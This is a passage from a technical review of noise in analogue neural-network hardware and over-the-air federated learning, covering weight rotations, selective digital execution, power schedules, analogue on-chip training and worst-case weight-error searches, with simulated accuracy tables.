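The simplest useful rotation replaces two numbers a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Doing this twice restores the original pair. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its weights are

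| | Original weights | Weights after both rotations |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 2.0, 0.2 | 1.2, 1.2 |
| Second output | 0.4, −0.2 | 1.0, 0.6 |

With μ set to zero, the original weights turn the inputs (1, 3) into 2.6 and −0.2. In the rotated version, the inputs become (2.83, −1.41) and the cells return 1.70 and 1.98. Rotating these outputs back gives 2.6 and −0.2 again.

Rotation lowers the largest weight from 2.0 to 1.2. With noise at 3% of the largest weight, the error on each weight falls from 0.06 to 0.036. The length of the input stays at about 3.2, so the typical error in each output falls from 0.19 to 0.11.

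Larger rotations of this kind, called Hadamard matrices, also use only sums and differences. A Hadamard matrix of size 256 spreads one large weight over 256 positions, each with a sixteenth of its size. The two rotations together reduced the ratio of the largest weight to the typical weight by a median factor of 2.5 across the layers of ViT-B/16, an image transformer, and 2.9 across those of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. If the noise is proportional to the largest weight, this reduction raises the WNR by 8 to 9 dB.

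These changes help only when the largest weight sets the noise level, so they would not help a network sent by radio, as in AirNet. At fixed average power, the effect of Gaussian noise depends on the sum of the squared weights, which rotation leaves unchanged (4.24 in both versions of the example).

### Centring, and the limits on rotation

Subtracting μ, called centring, removes a constant part of the calculation from the noisy cells. If an input varies between 9 and 11, an error of 0.05 in its weight shifts the output by about 0.5 every time. After the circuits subtract 10, the remaining input is at most 1 in size, so the shift is at most 0.05. The constant part accounts for 32% of the squared input length in a typical layer of Qwen3-1.7B, so removing it should lower the typical error from weight noise by about 18%. In ViT-B/16 the share is only 8%, and centring hardly changed its accuracy.

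The output rotation also evens out the outputs before conversion. A 4-bit converter distinguishes only 16 levels, so if the largest output is 8 and most are near 1, the steps are about 1 wide and most outputs round to 0 or 1. Narrowing the converter's range makes the steps finer but clips the large outputs. In one type of layer, rotation reduced the ratio of the largest output to the typical one about fourfold.

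Rotations designed for digital chips can reduce accuracy on analogue ones. Some resistive-memory designs subtract a reference current from every column. If the cells drift and the reference doesn't, every column gets the same error. An ordinary Hadamard block of size 256 turns an error of 0.1 on every output into an error of 1.6 on one. Karfakis and Gupta therefore use "regular" blocks, whose rows each add up to 1, so a shared error stays at 0.1 everywhere. With a fixed reference, ViT-B/16 scored 82.7% with regular blocks and 0.0% with ordinary ones. With a reference that aged along with the cells, the choice of block made almost no difference.

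Input rotations have to stay within one grid of cells. A wide layer occupies several grids, each with its own converters, and rotating inputs across all of them would spread one unusually large input into every grid. In some layers of Llama-3.2-1B, rotating across grids raised the conversion error by 62%.

One outlier in Qwen3-1.7B was too large for rotation to handle. The token that opens every prompt produced a value of 17,616 in the second layer, where the other tokens' values never exceeded 9. Because this token is always the same, the system can process it digitally once and store the result. This change alone lowered the model's perplexity on simulated phase-change memory from about 229 to 22. Karfakis and Gupta processed the token this way in all their language-model tests, including those of unmodified models.

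### Accuracy without retraining

On simulated resistive memory with 6-bit converters, one day after programming, the new layout raised ViT-B/16's ImageNet score from 37.4% to 82.9%, compared with 84.5% on a digital computer. It raised the average score of Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights, from 27.0% to 72.2% on four multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 74.4% on a digital computer. Guessing would score about 25% on these benchmarks.

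With 6-bit or 8-bit converters, every image network came within 4.2 points of its digital accuracy on both kinds of memory. Small language models did less well. The next table gives averages over the same four benchmarks on resistive memory with 4-bit converters. It includes QuaRot, a 2024 rotation method for digital chips, which Karfakis and Gupta applied directly to the analogue grids.

| Model | Unmodified | QuaRot | New layout | Digital |
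|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.2% | 26.5% | 42.0% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.7% | 29.6% | 48.2% | 59.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 24.9% | 26.5% | 61.2% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.4% | 52.4% | 63.1% | 70.7% |
| Phi-4 | 31.5% | 26.6% | 70.9% | 74.4% |

These jumps are larger than they would be on a chip with more flexible settings. The unmodified networks collapse partly because a whole grid shares one scale and one output range. When Karfakis and Gupta gave the unmodified networks separate settings for every column, the new layout with shared settings was still at least as accurate, but its lead never exceeded 6 points. A designer could therefore get much of the same accuracy without the new layout by adding the circuitry for separate settings. The new layout saves that circuitry by making the simpler chip usable.

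The image networks also lost at most 1.7 points over five days after a single calibration one second after programming. ResNet-50 with AdaBS, which updates normalisation statistics, stayed 5.2 points behind on phase-change memory and 13.5 points behind on resistive memory, even when those statistics were fresh at the time of reading.

The rotations and centring add less than 1% to the number of operations in the model. A rotation in blocks of 256 takes about seven additions per number, whereas each output of a layer can need thousands of multiplications. That figure excludes data movement, so the increase in time and energy could be larger than 1%, especially since the digital circuits of an analogue chip are often its bottleneck.

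The method also needs data to find the average inputs and set the converter ranges. Karfakis and Gupta used 1,024 images for each of these steps in the image networks, and about 8,000 tokens per benchmark for the language models. They took the language data from the same benchmarks as the test questions, but not from the questions themselves. A vendor with less representative data might get somewhat worse ranges.

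### Compared with hardware-aware training

Karfakis and Gupta compare their results with two sets of published figures for retrained networks. The ResNet figures come from Rasch and colleagues, who applied the injected noise in both the forward and backward passes, and the language-model figures come from Büchel and colleagues.

| Network and memory | Unmodified | Hardware-aware training | New layout |
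|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, phase-change | 61.3% | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-18, phase-change | 56.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| ResNet-50, resistive | 58.1% | 72.4% | 72.8% |
| ResNet-18, resistive | 44.9% | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| Phi-3-mini, phase-change | 72.9% | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, phase-change | 36.4% | 45.5% | 42.8% |

Retraining and the new layout work about equally well for the ResNets, but retraining works better for the language models. If the loss from rounding inputs and outputs is included, retraining recovers roughly 70% of the lost accuracy in both language models, while the new layout recovers about 60% in Phi-3-mini and half in Llama-3.2-1B. However, retraining Phi-3-mini took 22,080 GPU-hours, while changing the layout requires no weight training.

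One weakness of the comparison is that Karfakis and Gupta did not rerun the retrained networks. They rebuilt the simulated hardware from the published descriptions and tested only the unmodified and rotated networks on it. They also had to adjust the simulation for the language models. Their first version was too mild, with the original Phi-3-mini scoring 77.9% under weight noise alone, compared with a published 76.5%, so they raised the programming noise by 10% to bring the two figures into line. At the lower noise level, the new layout scores 79.3% on Phi-3-mini and 44.5% on Llama-3.2-1B, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on this adjustment.

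In the ResNet tests, they also fitted the digital input scales, each column's output scale and the normalisation parameters, as Rasch and colleagues had done. This changed no stored weights, but it is more preparation than the method needs elsewhere. The language comparison covers only four multiple-choice benchmarks and leaves out GSM8K, where noise did some of the worst damage to both models.

All the figures in the table are simulated. The simulator includes programming noise, read noise and drift, and in a separate test, voltage losses along the wires changed ViT-B/16's accuracy by less than 0.4 points. But the chip experiments with noise-trained networks revealed errors that had not appeared in simulations, and rotated networks have not been tested on a chip in this work.

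### Why the verdict of 2025 no longer holds

In 2025, Büchel and colleagues concluded that methods applied after training give no robustness to analogue noise. Their evidence was SpinQuant, which rotates a network and then rounds its weights to 4 bits. Even with input ranges recalculated for every token, which is impractical on most analogue chips, SpinQuant's version of Phi-3-mini fell from 67.6% to 43.7% under the chip's noise. They nevertheless ended the paper by suggesting a post-training method as a better alternative to resource-intensive training.

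That conclusion was too broad for its evidence. SpinQuant was designed to make rounding accurate, and the test combined its rotations with 4-bit weights. Karfakis and Gupta store the rotated weights as continuous values, so the only weight errors come from the cells. They also fit the rotations to the grids, centre the inputs and keep the first token digital.

It remains unclear which difference matters most. Rounding alone lowered Phi-3-mini's score by about 2.5 points, and noise alone lowered the unrotated original's by 8. Together that is about 10.5 points, far less than the 26 lost with SpinQuant. The wrong kind of rotation may do harm by itself. On phase-change memory with 4-bit converters, QuaRot lowered Phi-4's score from 58.1% to 25.6%, while the new layout raised it to 69.4%. But the problem with shared errors can't explain SpinQuant's loss, because the noise in that test was independent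 for every weight.

### Rescaling instead of rotating

An older way to change the layout is to divide an input by a number and multiply its weights by the same number. An input of 20 and a weight of 0.1 give 2, and so do an input of 2 and a weight of 1. Digital methods do this to shrink large inputs, which are hard to round. But on an analogue chip, the enlarged weight may become the largest in its grid and increase the noise on all the others. In Karfakis and Gupta's tests, the accuracy of image networks prepared with these digital methods collapsed in most settings.

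NORA (Hou et al., 2025) sets the rescaling to account for analogue noise. It works well on suitable hardware, but it needs separate settings for every column and input ranges that adjust while the network runs. Rotated networks with neither feature stayed within 1.6 points of NORA, and those with per-column settings beat it. NORA also does not address drift. It looks like a reasonable choice for a chip that already has the flexible converters, but it doesn't seem to justify building them.

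### Keeping the most sensitive parts digital

If errors in a small part of a network cause most of the damage, a designer can run that part on ordinary digital circuits. Rasch and colleagues' simulations suggested this approach for two of the ResNets. In 2026, several groups applied it to language models, including some that are too large to retrain cheaply.

*Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that contain many small subnetworks, called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token, so most weights are idle at any moment. Every token still passes through the attention layers and the final output layer, which hold about 5% of the 7 billion weights in OLMoE. Running only the attention layers on noisy cells reduced accuracy more than running seven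 eighths of the experts on them.

They therefore keep the always-active parts digital, along with the experts most sensitive to noise. To score an expert's sensitivity, they find the largest norm of any unit's input weights in each of its weight matrices, then multiply these norms together. Experts that handle common tokens tend to grow large weights, and the chip's noise grows with the weights. For a simplified model, they prove that moving such experts to digital circuits lets the rest tolerate (1 − α)/α times as much noise, where α is the share of examples that depend on the rarer tokens. With α at 0.1, that is nine times as much. This factor applies to the guaranteed tolerance, and real models gain less.

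The table gives OLMoE's average accuracy over eight benchmarks, at the programming noise of IBM's 64-core chip and at 2.5 times that noise, with estimates of speed and energy use.

| Share of weights in digital | Normal noise | 2.5 times the noise | Tokens per second | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 49.7% | 768 | 23,949 |
| 5% (always-active parts) | 62.0% | 56.7% | 49,781 | 124 |
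| 17% (plus one eighth of experts) | 62.4% | 58.6% | 24,924 | 62 |
| 29% (plus one quarter of experts) | 62.5% | 59.6% | 14,514 | 36 |
| All | 63.2% | 63.2% | 4,220 | 11 |

Under strong noise, moving the first 5% of the weights to digital circuits recovers about half of the lost accuracy, and moving the next 24% recovers only another fifth. But moving even the first 5% raises the energy used per token nearly 200-fold, although that is still about a twelfth of what an all-digital design uses. At normal noise, where the whole chip loses only 2 points of accuracy, few designers would accept that increase to gain one point, unless they also need the higher speed.

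*ROMER* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) leaves everything on the analogue chip and overwrites the least used experts with second copies of the busiest ones, so that the errors of the two copies partly cancel. It also pulls the router's scores closer together, because noise nearly doubled their variance and made the router overconfident in choosing experts. In DeepSeek-MoE, with 16 billion weights, simulated noise at 80 °C raised perplexity from 18.9 to 28.4, and ROMER brought it down to 22.5. Unlike rotation, ROMER changes what the network computes. A rarely used expert may matter a great deal for some unusual topic, and losing it would barely change the average perplexity on ordinary text.

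Some designs also use analogue cells to store a language model's keys and values, two lists of numbers per token that its attention layers use when processing later tokens. In *Selective KV Cache Protection*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) store these lists digitally for the first 8 tokens and the latest 120, and leave the rest in noisy analogue cells. This lowered average perplexity across nine models from 33.91 to 11.95, compared with 11.06 without noise. Two very small models account for much of that drop. For Qwen3-8B, perplexity fell from 15.54 to 10.67, close to the noise-free 10.64.

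This protects stored attention data but not the weights. It does, however, support the finding about the opening token, which attracts a large share of the attention in every later step, so an error there affects the whole text. At a simulated 100 °C, the protection raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 42.7% to 80.2% for an estimated 3% more energy. The noise model came from measurements of hundreds of chips, but the language models did not run on those chips.

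### Combining a new layout with noise training

Karfakis and Gupta compare their layout with retraining but report no network that uses both. Combining them may help, though possibly by less than the sum of their separate benefits.

Much of the gain from retraining language models came from weight clipping, which removes large weights, as rotation does. Smaller grids, which also limit how many weights an outlier affects, did not help the retrained Phi-3-mini. Büchel and colleagues attribute this to its weights already being similar in size. Rotating that model would probably add little protection against weight noise, though centring and the output rotation could still help its converters.

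Rotation should preserve the part of the gain that comes from flat minima. If every weight receives independent Gaussian noise of the same strength, the noise has the same distribution after any rotation. The network therefore tolerates as much noise after rotation as before, and it receives less noise because its largest weight is smaller.

This suggests rotating first and training afterwards. The rotation would remove most outliers without changing the network's function, so training would need less clipping, which might preserve more of the clean accuracy. Training might also need fewer tokens. The closest evidence comes from Isik and colleagues' storage experiments, where the cells were already being used better and adding noise-injection training raised ResNet-50's accuracy by a further 1.6 points. A gain of that size would close the remaining gap on Phi-3-mini, but not on Llama-3.2-1B.

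## When the noise strikes during training

The defences so far protect a network already trained on reliable hardware. When devices train a model together by radio, or a chip trains its own weights, noise disturbs the weights while they are still changing. Noise-injection training doesn't solve this problem, because the unavoidable noise stays in the stored weights instead of disappearing after each step.

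### One round of over-the-air training

In federated learning, a server such as a base station coordinates devices that train a shared model on their private data. Shao and colleagues describe one round with over-the-air aggregation:

1. The base station broadcasts the current model.
2. Some of the devices train it on their own data.
3. These devices all send the changes in their weights at the same time.
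4. The base station divides the noisy sum by the number of active devices and adds the result to the model.

Suppose a weight is 0.50 and four devices compute changes of 0.04, 0.01, −0.02 and 0.05. The changes sum to 0.08, so their average is 0.02 and the new weight should be 0.52. If the channel adds 0.02 to the sum, the base station receives 0.10 and sets the weight to 0.525. All the devices start the next round from 0.525 and cannot detect that 0.005 of it is noise. The error shrinks only if later gradients push the weight back.

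The channel adds noise to the sum only once, however many devices take part, so the noise left after dividing by the number of devices shrinks as more devices join. With 40 devices, the same channel noise would shift the weight by 0.0005.

Differences in signal strength make the noise worse. For the sum to be correct, each device must compensate for its own channel's losses, and a device with a very weak channel may not have enough power. One established method scales every device's signal down to suit the weakest channel. *Over-the-Air Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Mobile Wireless Networks* (2026) points out that the server must then amplify what it receives, including the noise. If the other devices have to send at a tenth of their normal amplitude, the noise in the average grows tenfold. Leaving out the weakest devices avoids this but biases the model towards the data of people with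 good reception. Channel statistics collected in advance also become outdated quickly when devices move.

### Why flat minima give little protection

A model with a single weight shows why stored noise behaves differently. It is only an illustration, since a real network has many interacting weights. Let the loss be hw²/2, where h is the curvature and the best weight is 0. One round of training is then

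w ← (1 − ηh)·w + s·ξ

where η is the learning rate, s the standard deviation of the noise added in each round, and ξ a fresh draw from a standard Gaussian. The gradient removes a fraction ηh of the current error, and the channel adds a new one. The weight still contains what is left of every earlier error.

In the long run these two effects balance. If the variance of w is V before a round, it is (1 − ηh)²V + s² afterwards. Setting the two equal gives

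V = s² / (1 − (1 − ηh)²)

The average excess loss is hV/2. When ηh is small, this is about s²/(4η), which doesn't depend on h. With s = 0.01 and η = 0.1, making the minimum ten times flatter, from h = 1 to h = 0.1, reduces the excess loss from 0.000263 to 0.000251, or less than 5%.

A flat minimum tolerates larger errors, but its weaker gradient also lets them grow larger, and during training the two effects nearly cancel. Deployment noise does not accumulate. A single error of the same size adds hs²/2 to the loss on average, so at deployment the flatter minimum cuts the excess loss tenfold.

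Flatness does help in short runs. If training starts at w = 0, the errors at first add up, so after T rounds the variance is about Ts² and the excess loss is about hTs²/2, which is proportional to the curvature h. The table gives exact values from the model, in millionths.

| Rounds | Excess loss, h = 1 | Excess loss, h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 |
| 5 | 171 | 24 |
| 20 | 259 | 83 |
| 100 | 263 | 218 |
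| Long run | 263 | 251 |

The short-run formula holds only while the number of rounds is far below 1/(2ηh), which is 5 for h = 1 and 50 for h = 0.1. In an almost flat direction with h = 0.001, this value would be 5,000 rounds, longer than many training runs. Large networks have many almost flat directions, so flatness may help a real network somewhat more than the long-run formula implies. In very sharp directions, the excess loss is higher than the long-run formula gives. It is 0.0005 at h = 10, and from h = 20 the errors grow without limit.

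Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Over-the-Air Federated Learning with Joint Adaptive Computation and Power Control*, prove a limit of the same form for models with many weights. If the devices send their weights without any special scaling, the average squared distance from the best weights stays, in the long run, at or above

(η²σ² + σ_c²) / (1 − (1 − ηL)²)

where σ_c² is the variance of the channel noise, σ² the variance that comes from training on random samples of data, and L an upper limit on the curvature. More rounds of training cannot remove this error.

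The formulas also show that lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, as engineers usually do to settle it down, can increase the excess loss. If s stays at 0.01 while η falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the excess loss in the one-weight model rises tenfold to 0.0025, because the gradient corrects errors more slowly. If s falls along with η, to 0.001, the excess loss drops to 0.000025. An effective remedy therefore has to reduce the noise as training converges.

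### Remedies from before 2021

To deal with noisy weights, other groups had already changed the training loss or the way devices transmit by 2021. Shao and colleagues were therefore too broad when they wrote that year that all earlier work had left noisy weights "unprocessed" during training and that the problem remained open. They may well have been the first, though, to estimate the clean sum from the noisy one.

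Ang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Federated Learning with Noisy Communication*, had also called the problem open. They considered noise both in the sum that the server receives and in the model that it broadcasts. Their first method adds a penalty to each device's loss:

new loss = F(w) + σ²·‖∇F(w)‖²

Here F is the original loss, ∇F its gradient and σ² the total noise variance. The penalty is meant to steer training towards flat regions. In simulations, a simple classifier learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones under noise with a variance of 1. The penalty gave higher accuracy than training that ignored the noise, and the gap widened over the rounds. A second method, for noise of limited size, also improved accuracy. It trains with sampled noise of the largest permitted size and averages gradients over the rounds.

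The theory behind the first method is weak. The convergence proof leaves the channel noise out of the weight updates, so it doesn't cover noise that builds up. It also takes the gradient of the penalty to be σ²∇F, but the correct gradient is 2σ²H∇F, where H is the Hessian.

In the one-weight model, the penalty helps by pulling the weight back harder. With a noise variance of 1 and h = 1, it triples the pull and cuts the long-run excess loss by more than 60%. Tripling the learning rate would have exactly the same effect. The simulations therefore don't show that flatness caused the improvement.

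*Over-the-Air Federated Learning from Heterogeneous Data* (Sery, Shlezinger and colleagues, 2020) presents COTAF, a method that reduces the noise itself. It relies on weight changes getting smaller as training converges. Each device multiplies its changes by a common factor before sending them, and the server divides the sum by the same factor. The factor is as large as the power limit allows for changes of the expected size. If the factor is 10, channel noise of 0.02 becomes 0.002. Once the changes are ten times smaller, the factor can rise to 100, which reduces the noise to 0.0002.

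Sery and colleagues prove that training then converges about as fast as it would without noise. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have. It allows for devices with different kinds of data, and an extension covers channels of varying strength if the devices know their channels' state.

One of their results is for a weighted average of past models instead of the last one. Averaging over rounds can cancel some of the noise, but it works poorly in flat directions, where each error persists for many rounds. In the one-weight model, a plain average over 100 rounds cuts the long-run excess loss by 83% for h = 1 but only 27% for h = 0.1.

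### How fast the noise has to fall

Wei and Shen (2021), in *Federated Learning over Noisy Channels*, worked out how much noise training can tolerate in each round. Ordinary training is already noisy because each step uses a small random sample of the data. A falling learning rate gradually suppresses this sampling noise, and channel noise does little harm if it shrinks at least as fast as the sampling noise. With a learning rate proportional to 1/t in round t, the variance of the channel noise must fall at least as fast as 1/t².

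The SNR this requires on the radio link depends on whether the devices send complete weights or weight changes. Complete weights stay about the same size throughout training, so the SNR has to rise in proportion to t², which means a hundredfold increase (20 dB) between rounds 50 and 500. Weight changes shrink as training converges, so a constant SNR is enough. The server usually has to broadcast complete weights, and therefore needs the rising SNR, because different devices take part in each round and new ones don't have the previous model.

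Wei and Shen tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 simulated devices, 10 of which took part in each of 500 rounds. They compared constant power, at an SNR of 10 dB, with power that rose in proportion to t² but used the same total energy. When the devices sent weight changes, only the server's power rose.

| What devices send, and how the data is spread | No noise | Equal power | Rising power |
|---|---|---|---|
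| Complete weights, even data | 79.5% | 71.7% | 78.9% |
| Complete weights, uneven data | 54.3% | 44.3% | 52.1% |
| Weight changes, even data | 79.5% | 73.9% | 78.9% |
| Weight changes, uneven data | 54.3% | 47.7% | 53.2% |

Raising the power over the rounds recovered most of the lost accuracy without using more energy. The power stayed below its average until about round 290 and ended at about three times the average. Saving power for later rounds makes sense because fewer rounds remain to correct their noise. When all the devices took part in every round and had uneven data, accuracy under equal power even fell between rounds 350 and 500. Raising the power more slowly, in proportion to t or log t, helped very little.

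When transmission power is fixed, devices can repeat their transmissions and average the copies. Wei and Shen increased the number of copies from 1 to 25 over the 500 rounds. Accuracy reached 75.6% with even data and 47.8% with uneven data, both lower than with rising power. The scheme also needs about 18 transmissions per round on average, which uses up much of the time saved by sending everything at once.

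Both schedules depend on knowing the number of rounds in advance. Wei and Shen's proofs, like those of Sery and colleagues, assume a bowl-shaped loss, so the evidence for neural networks comes from the experiments.

A little stored noise may occasionally help. On CIFAR-10, Sery and colleagues trained a more accurate network with COTAF than without noise. They suggest that noise that fades during training helps it escape poor local minima. But the benefit is not reliable, since the noisy runs in Wei and Shen's experiments never beat the noise-free ones.

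More recent methods adapt to differences between devices. Yang and colleagues let each device choose its number of local training steps to suit its transmission power, and prove that this matches the convergence rate of noise-free training. *Channel-Adaptive Robust Aggregation for Over-the-Air Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) describes a method that suppresses more of the accumulated noise than COTAF when devices train for different numbers of steps, and the same amount when they all train for the same number.

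### Repairing the sum in every round

Shao and colleagues corrected the received sum in each round with their repair for noisy weights, a scale and a shift chosen with a few labelled examples. They simulated 20 devices training a shared CIFAR-10 classifier, with 4 active per round. Each device had 2,500 images, 2,000 chosen at random and the rest mostly from one class, so the data was only mildly uneven. An active device trained for five passes through its images before sending its changes.

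Without noise, ShuffleNet V2 reached 83.01% accuracy and ResNet18 89.52%. The next table shows how much more noise the repair allowed at a given accuracy.

| Network | Accuracy at which the gain is measured | Gain | Increase in tolerable noise power |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet V2 | 60% | 1.7 dB | 1.5 times |
| ResNet18 | 60% | 13.4 dB | 22 times |
| ResNet18 | 80% | 8.3 dB | 7 times |

For ResNet18, these gains are much larger than the 3 dB that the best version of the repair achieved on an already trained copy of the same network. One likely reason is that each repair also improves the starting point for later rounds, so the benefit builds up, just as the noise would. But that should also apply to ShuffleNet V2, whose gain was small. Two such different results make it hard to predict the gain for a third network. The gain for ResNet18 also shrinks as the target gets closer to the noise-free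 accuracy, which matters because few people would want a network that has lost 30 points.

Each round, the server chose the scale and shift by testing them on 100 labelled images from the training set. In a real federated system, the training data stays on the devices, so the server would need a small labelled set of its own.

Keeping one scale and shift throughout training, chosen for final accuracy, worked better than choosing the best repair for each round. Choosing for each round hardly improved the final result, even using the test images to choose. A half-trained network performs badly even without noise, so its current accuracy is a poor guide to which repair will help later rounds. But finding the best fixed pair requires a full training run for each candidate.

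Shao and colleagues compared the repair only with using the noisy sum unrepaired. Their results don't show whether the repair beats COTAF or rising power, or helps when combined with them. Sending less noisy updates seems the safer choice if the devices can do so, because it needs no labelled data at the server.

### Using the noise for sampling and privacy

Some kinds of training need noise that stays in the weights. Bayesian learning estimates the range of weights that fit the data well, and the spread of their predictions shows how uncertain the model is. Langevin Monte Carlo does this by adding Gaussian noise to every gradient step, which keeps the weights changing, and using the values they take as samples of plausible weights. *Wireless Federated Langevin Monte Carlo* (2021) proposes using channel noise for this purpose.

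The noise must have the right strength. In the one-weight model, the standard choice is s² = 2η, which gives w a variance of about 1/h. The weight then varies more in flat directions, as it should, because the data constrain it less there. With η = 0.1, s has to be about 0.45, far more than the 0.01 used above. Devices can adjust the effective noise by changing their transmission power.

Channel noise can also protect privacy, because it hides what any one device has sent. Differential privacy defines this protection as a limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any message the server might receive. The 2021 paper uses the channel noise for both sampling and privacy.

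Zhang, Liu and Simeone (2022), in *Leveraging Channel Noise for Sampling and Privacy*, reduced each gradient entry to a single random bit and sent it digitally. At high enough SNR, this worked better than analogue transmission under the same kind of privacy requirement.

These uses conflict with the remedies above, because rising power and COTAF remove the noise that hides individual contributions. Designers who need both accuracy and privacy have to decide how much noise to keep.

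### Training on an analogue chip

A chip that trains its own weights changes them with voltage pulses, and in many devices upward and downward pulses change a weight by different amounts. Suppose an upward pulse adds 0.01·(1 − w) to a weight and a downward pulse subtracts 0.01·(1 + w). At w = 0.5 these changes are 0.005 and 0.015, so one pulse in each direction lowers the weight by about 0.01. Random gradients that average to zero therefore move every weight towards the value at which the two changes are equal, here 0. For this reason, *Assessing the Performance of Analog Training for Transfer Learning* (Fagbohungbe, Lammie and colleagues, 2025) concludes that ordinary gradient descent doesn't work on such chips.

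One tested algorithm, c-TTv2, collects the gradients in a separate set of analogue devices. It compares them with stored reference values, filters the result digitally and only then changes the weights. The references are never exact, so the algorithm cancels their errors by repeatedly flipping the sign of the incoming gradients and flipping the readings back afterwards. If the true gradient is 0.03 and the reference is off by 0.01, the normal reading is 0.04. The flipped reading is −0.03 + 0.01 = −0.02, which becomes 0.02 when flipped back. The two readings average to 0.03, the true gradient.

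Fagbohungbe and colleagues simulated this on a Swin image transformer with 26.6 million weights. They trained it digitally on CIFAR-10, transferred it to simulated resistive memory, and fine-tuned it there to distinguish two or five CIFAR-100 classes. Random variation in the pulses had almost no effect on accuracy. Noise in the initial transfer did not visibly reduce accuracy up to about 15% noise for two classes and 10% for five.

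Later gradients have time to correct the transfer noise because it occurs only once, before fine-tuning begins, but they can't do the same for channel noise, which is added every round. The chip still did about 2% worse than digital fine-tuning. Classifying images into two or five classes is also easy, and the tolerable noise was already lower for five classes than for two, so harder tasks may well need more precise hardware.

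Small updates cause a different problem. If a weight can range from −τ to τ in N steps, the smallest possible change is 2τ/N, or 0.02 when τ = 1 and N = 100. If training computes an update of 0.006 four times in a row, the chip applies none of them, and the weight stays the same even though the updates add up to 0.024, which is more than one step.

*Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* solves this by keeping a digital running total of the changes requested for each trained weight. When the total reaches the size of a step, the system sends a pulse and subtracts the step from the total. In the example, the total grows to 0.006, 0.012, 0.018 and then 0.024, at which point the chip raises the weight by 0.02 and 0.004 remains in the total.

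The next table shows simulated question-answering scores (F1) after 2,000 steps of adapter training with N = 100, with and without the running totals. Muon and AdamW are optimisers, and the noisy inputs have 7-bit precision and 2% random noise.

| Model and inputs | Muon, with totals | Muon, without | AdamW, with totals | AdamW, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, exact | 47.8 | 35.5 | 48.4 | 35.5 |
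| Llama-3-8B, noisy | 43.6 | 28.7 | 43.9 | 30.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, exact | 30.1 | 10.6 | 29.3 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, noisy | 25.2 | 8.9 | 23.7 | 9.0 |

With exact inputs and no running totals, both optimisers end at the same score, probably because no single update reached the size of a step and so the chip never changed the adapters. The smaller model's scores with noisy inputs fit this explanation, since it scored 9.1 without adapter training. On this hardware, the adapters seem to learn only when running totals are kept.

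Running totals don't remove the harm from coarse steps, because the finished adapter weights can still take only the available values. With Qwen2.5-7B, running totals, exact inputs and the Muon optimiser, the loss on new text was 0.682 for digital training, 0.712 with N = 100 and 0.790 with N = 20. The totals also count the pulses sent, not the resulting changes, so if a pulse misses its target, the error stays in the weight until a later gradient corrects it.

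Running totals need digital memory for every trained weight. Adapters need little of it, but training all 8 billion weights of a language model this way would take 32 GB for the totals alone, at 32 bits each.

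## What average accuracy leaves out

Noise-injection training lowers the average loss over random weight errors. It puts no limit on the loss from the worst errors of the same size, and in a large network that loss can be far higher than the average.

Suppose a class's score is the sum of d weights, each multiplied by an input of 1, and every weight is off by ε, either up or down. Errors with random signs mostly cancel, so they typically shift the score by about ε√d. If every error lowers the score, the shift is εd. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the typical random shift is about 1 and the worst is 100. If the correct class leads by 5, random errors change the answer less than once in a million draws, but lowering just over 500 weights by ε is enough to change it. The chance that all 10,000 random errors lower the score is 1 in 2^10,000, so in practice, random testing won't find the worst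 case.

The curvature penalty has the same limitation, because it acts on the sum of the curvature over all directions. If all the curvature of a network with 10,000 weights lay in one direction, an error along that direction would raise the loss 10,000 times as much as a typical random error of the same length.

### Searching for the worst errors

Some chips read each cell after writing it and correct the value until it is close enough, which puts a fixed limit on the programming error. Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), in *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, set this limit at 0.03 per weight and used gradient descent to search for the most damaging errors within it. For comparison, they drew 100,000 sets of random errors for each network. The table shows accuracy.

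| Network and task | No errors | Worst random draw | Worst found by search | Same search, after noise-injection training | Same search, after training on searched errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | 99.1% | 97.3% | 7.4% | 18.6% | 98.3% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 60.1% | 4.3% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 88.8% | 0.0% | 32.8% | 34.8% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.2% | 25.3% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 7.4% |

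For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the search took 20 minutes and the random draws took 90 hours. Yan and colleagues conclude that existing ways of improving average accuracy do little for the worst case. This seems fair for the ResNets, but noise injection helped ConvNet almost as much as training on the errors found by the search. Writing the weights more precisely also helps, but programming then takes much longer. To keep the worst-case accuracy loss within 5 points, the error in each weight of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 had to be limited to 0.005, or 0.008 after training on errors found by the search.

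If a chip's errors really are independent, the error patterns found by search will never occur by chance on a manufactured chip. The worst randomly drawn patterns matter more in practice, and they lowered accuracy by 25 points for ConvNet and 40 for the Tiny ImageNet network. With 95% confidence, at most about 3 chips in 100,000 would do worse than that.

Real errors are not always independent, though, since drift and temperature can move many weights in the same direction. Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, studied shared errors in a simulated optical processor. It has 32 physical settings, such as the alignment of a lens, each of which affects a whole layer and can vary within a tolerance. For all 120 trained models, a search found a device within these tolerances whose error was 1.06 to 2.71 times the largest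 error among 1,000 random devices. The gap is probably much smaller than on Yan and colleagues' chips because only 32 numbers can vary, compared with millions on those chips.

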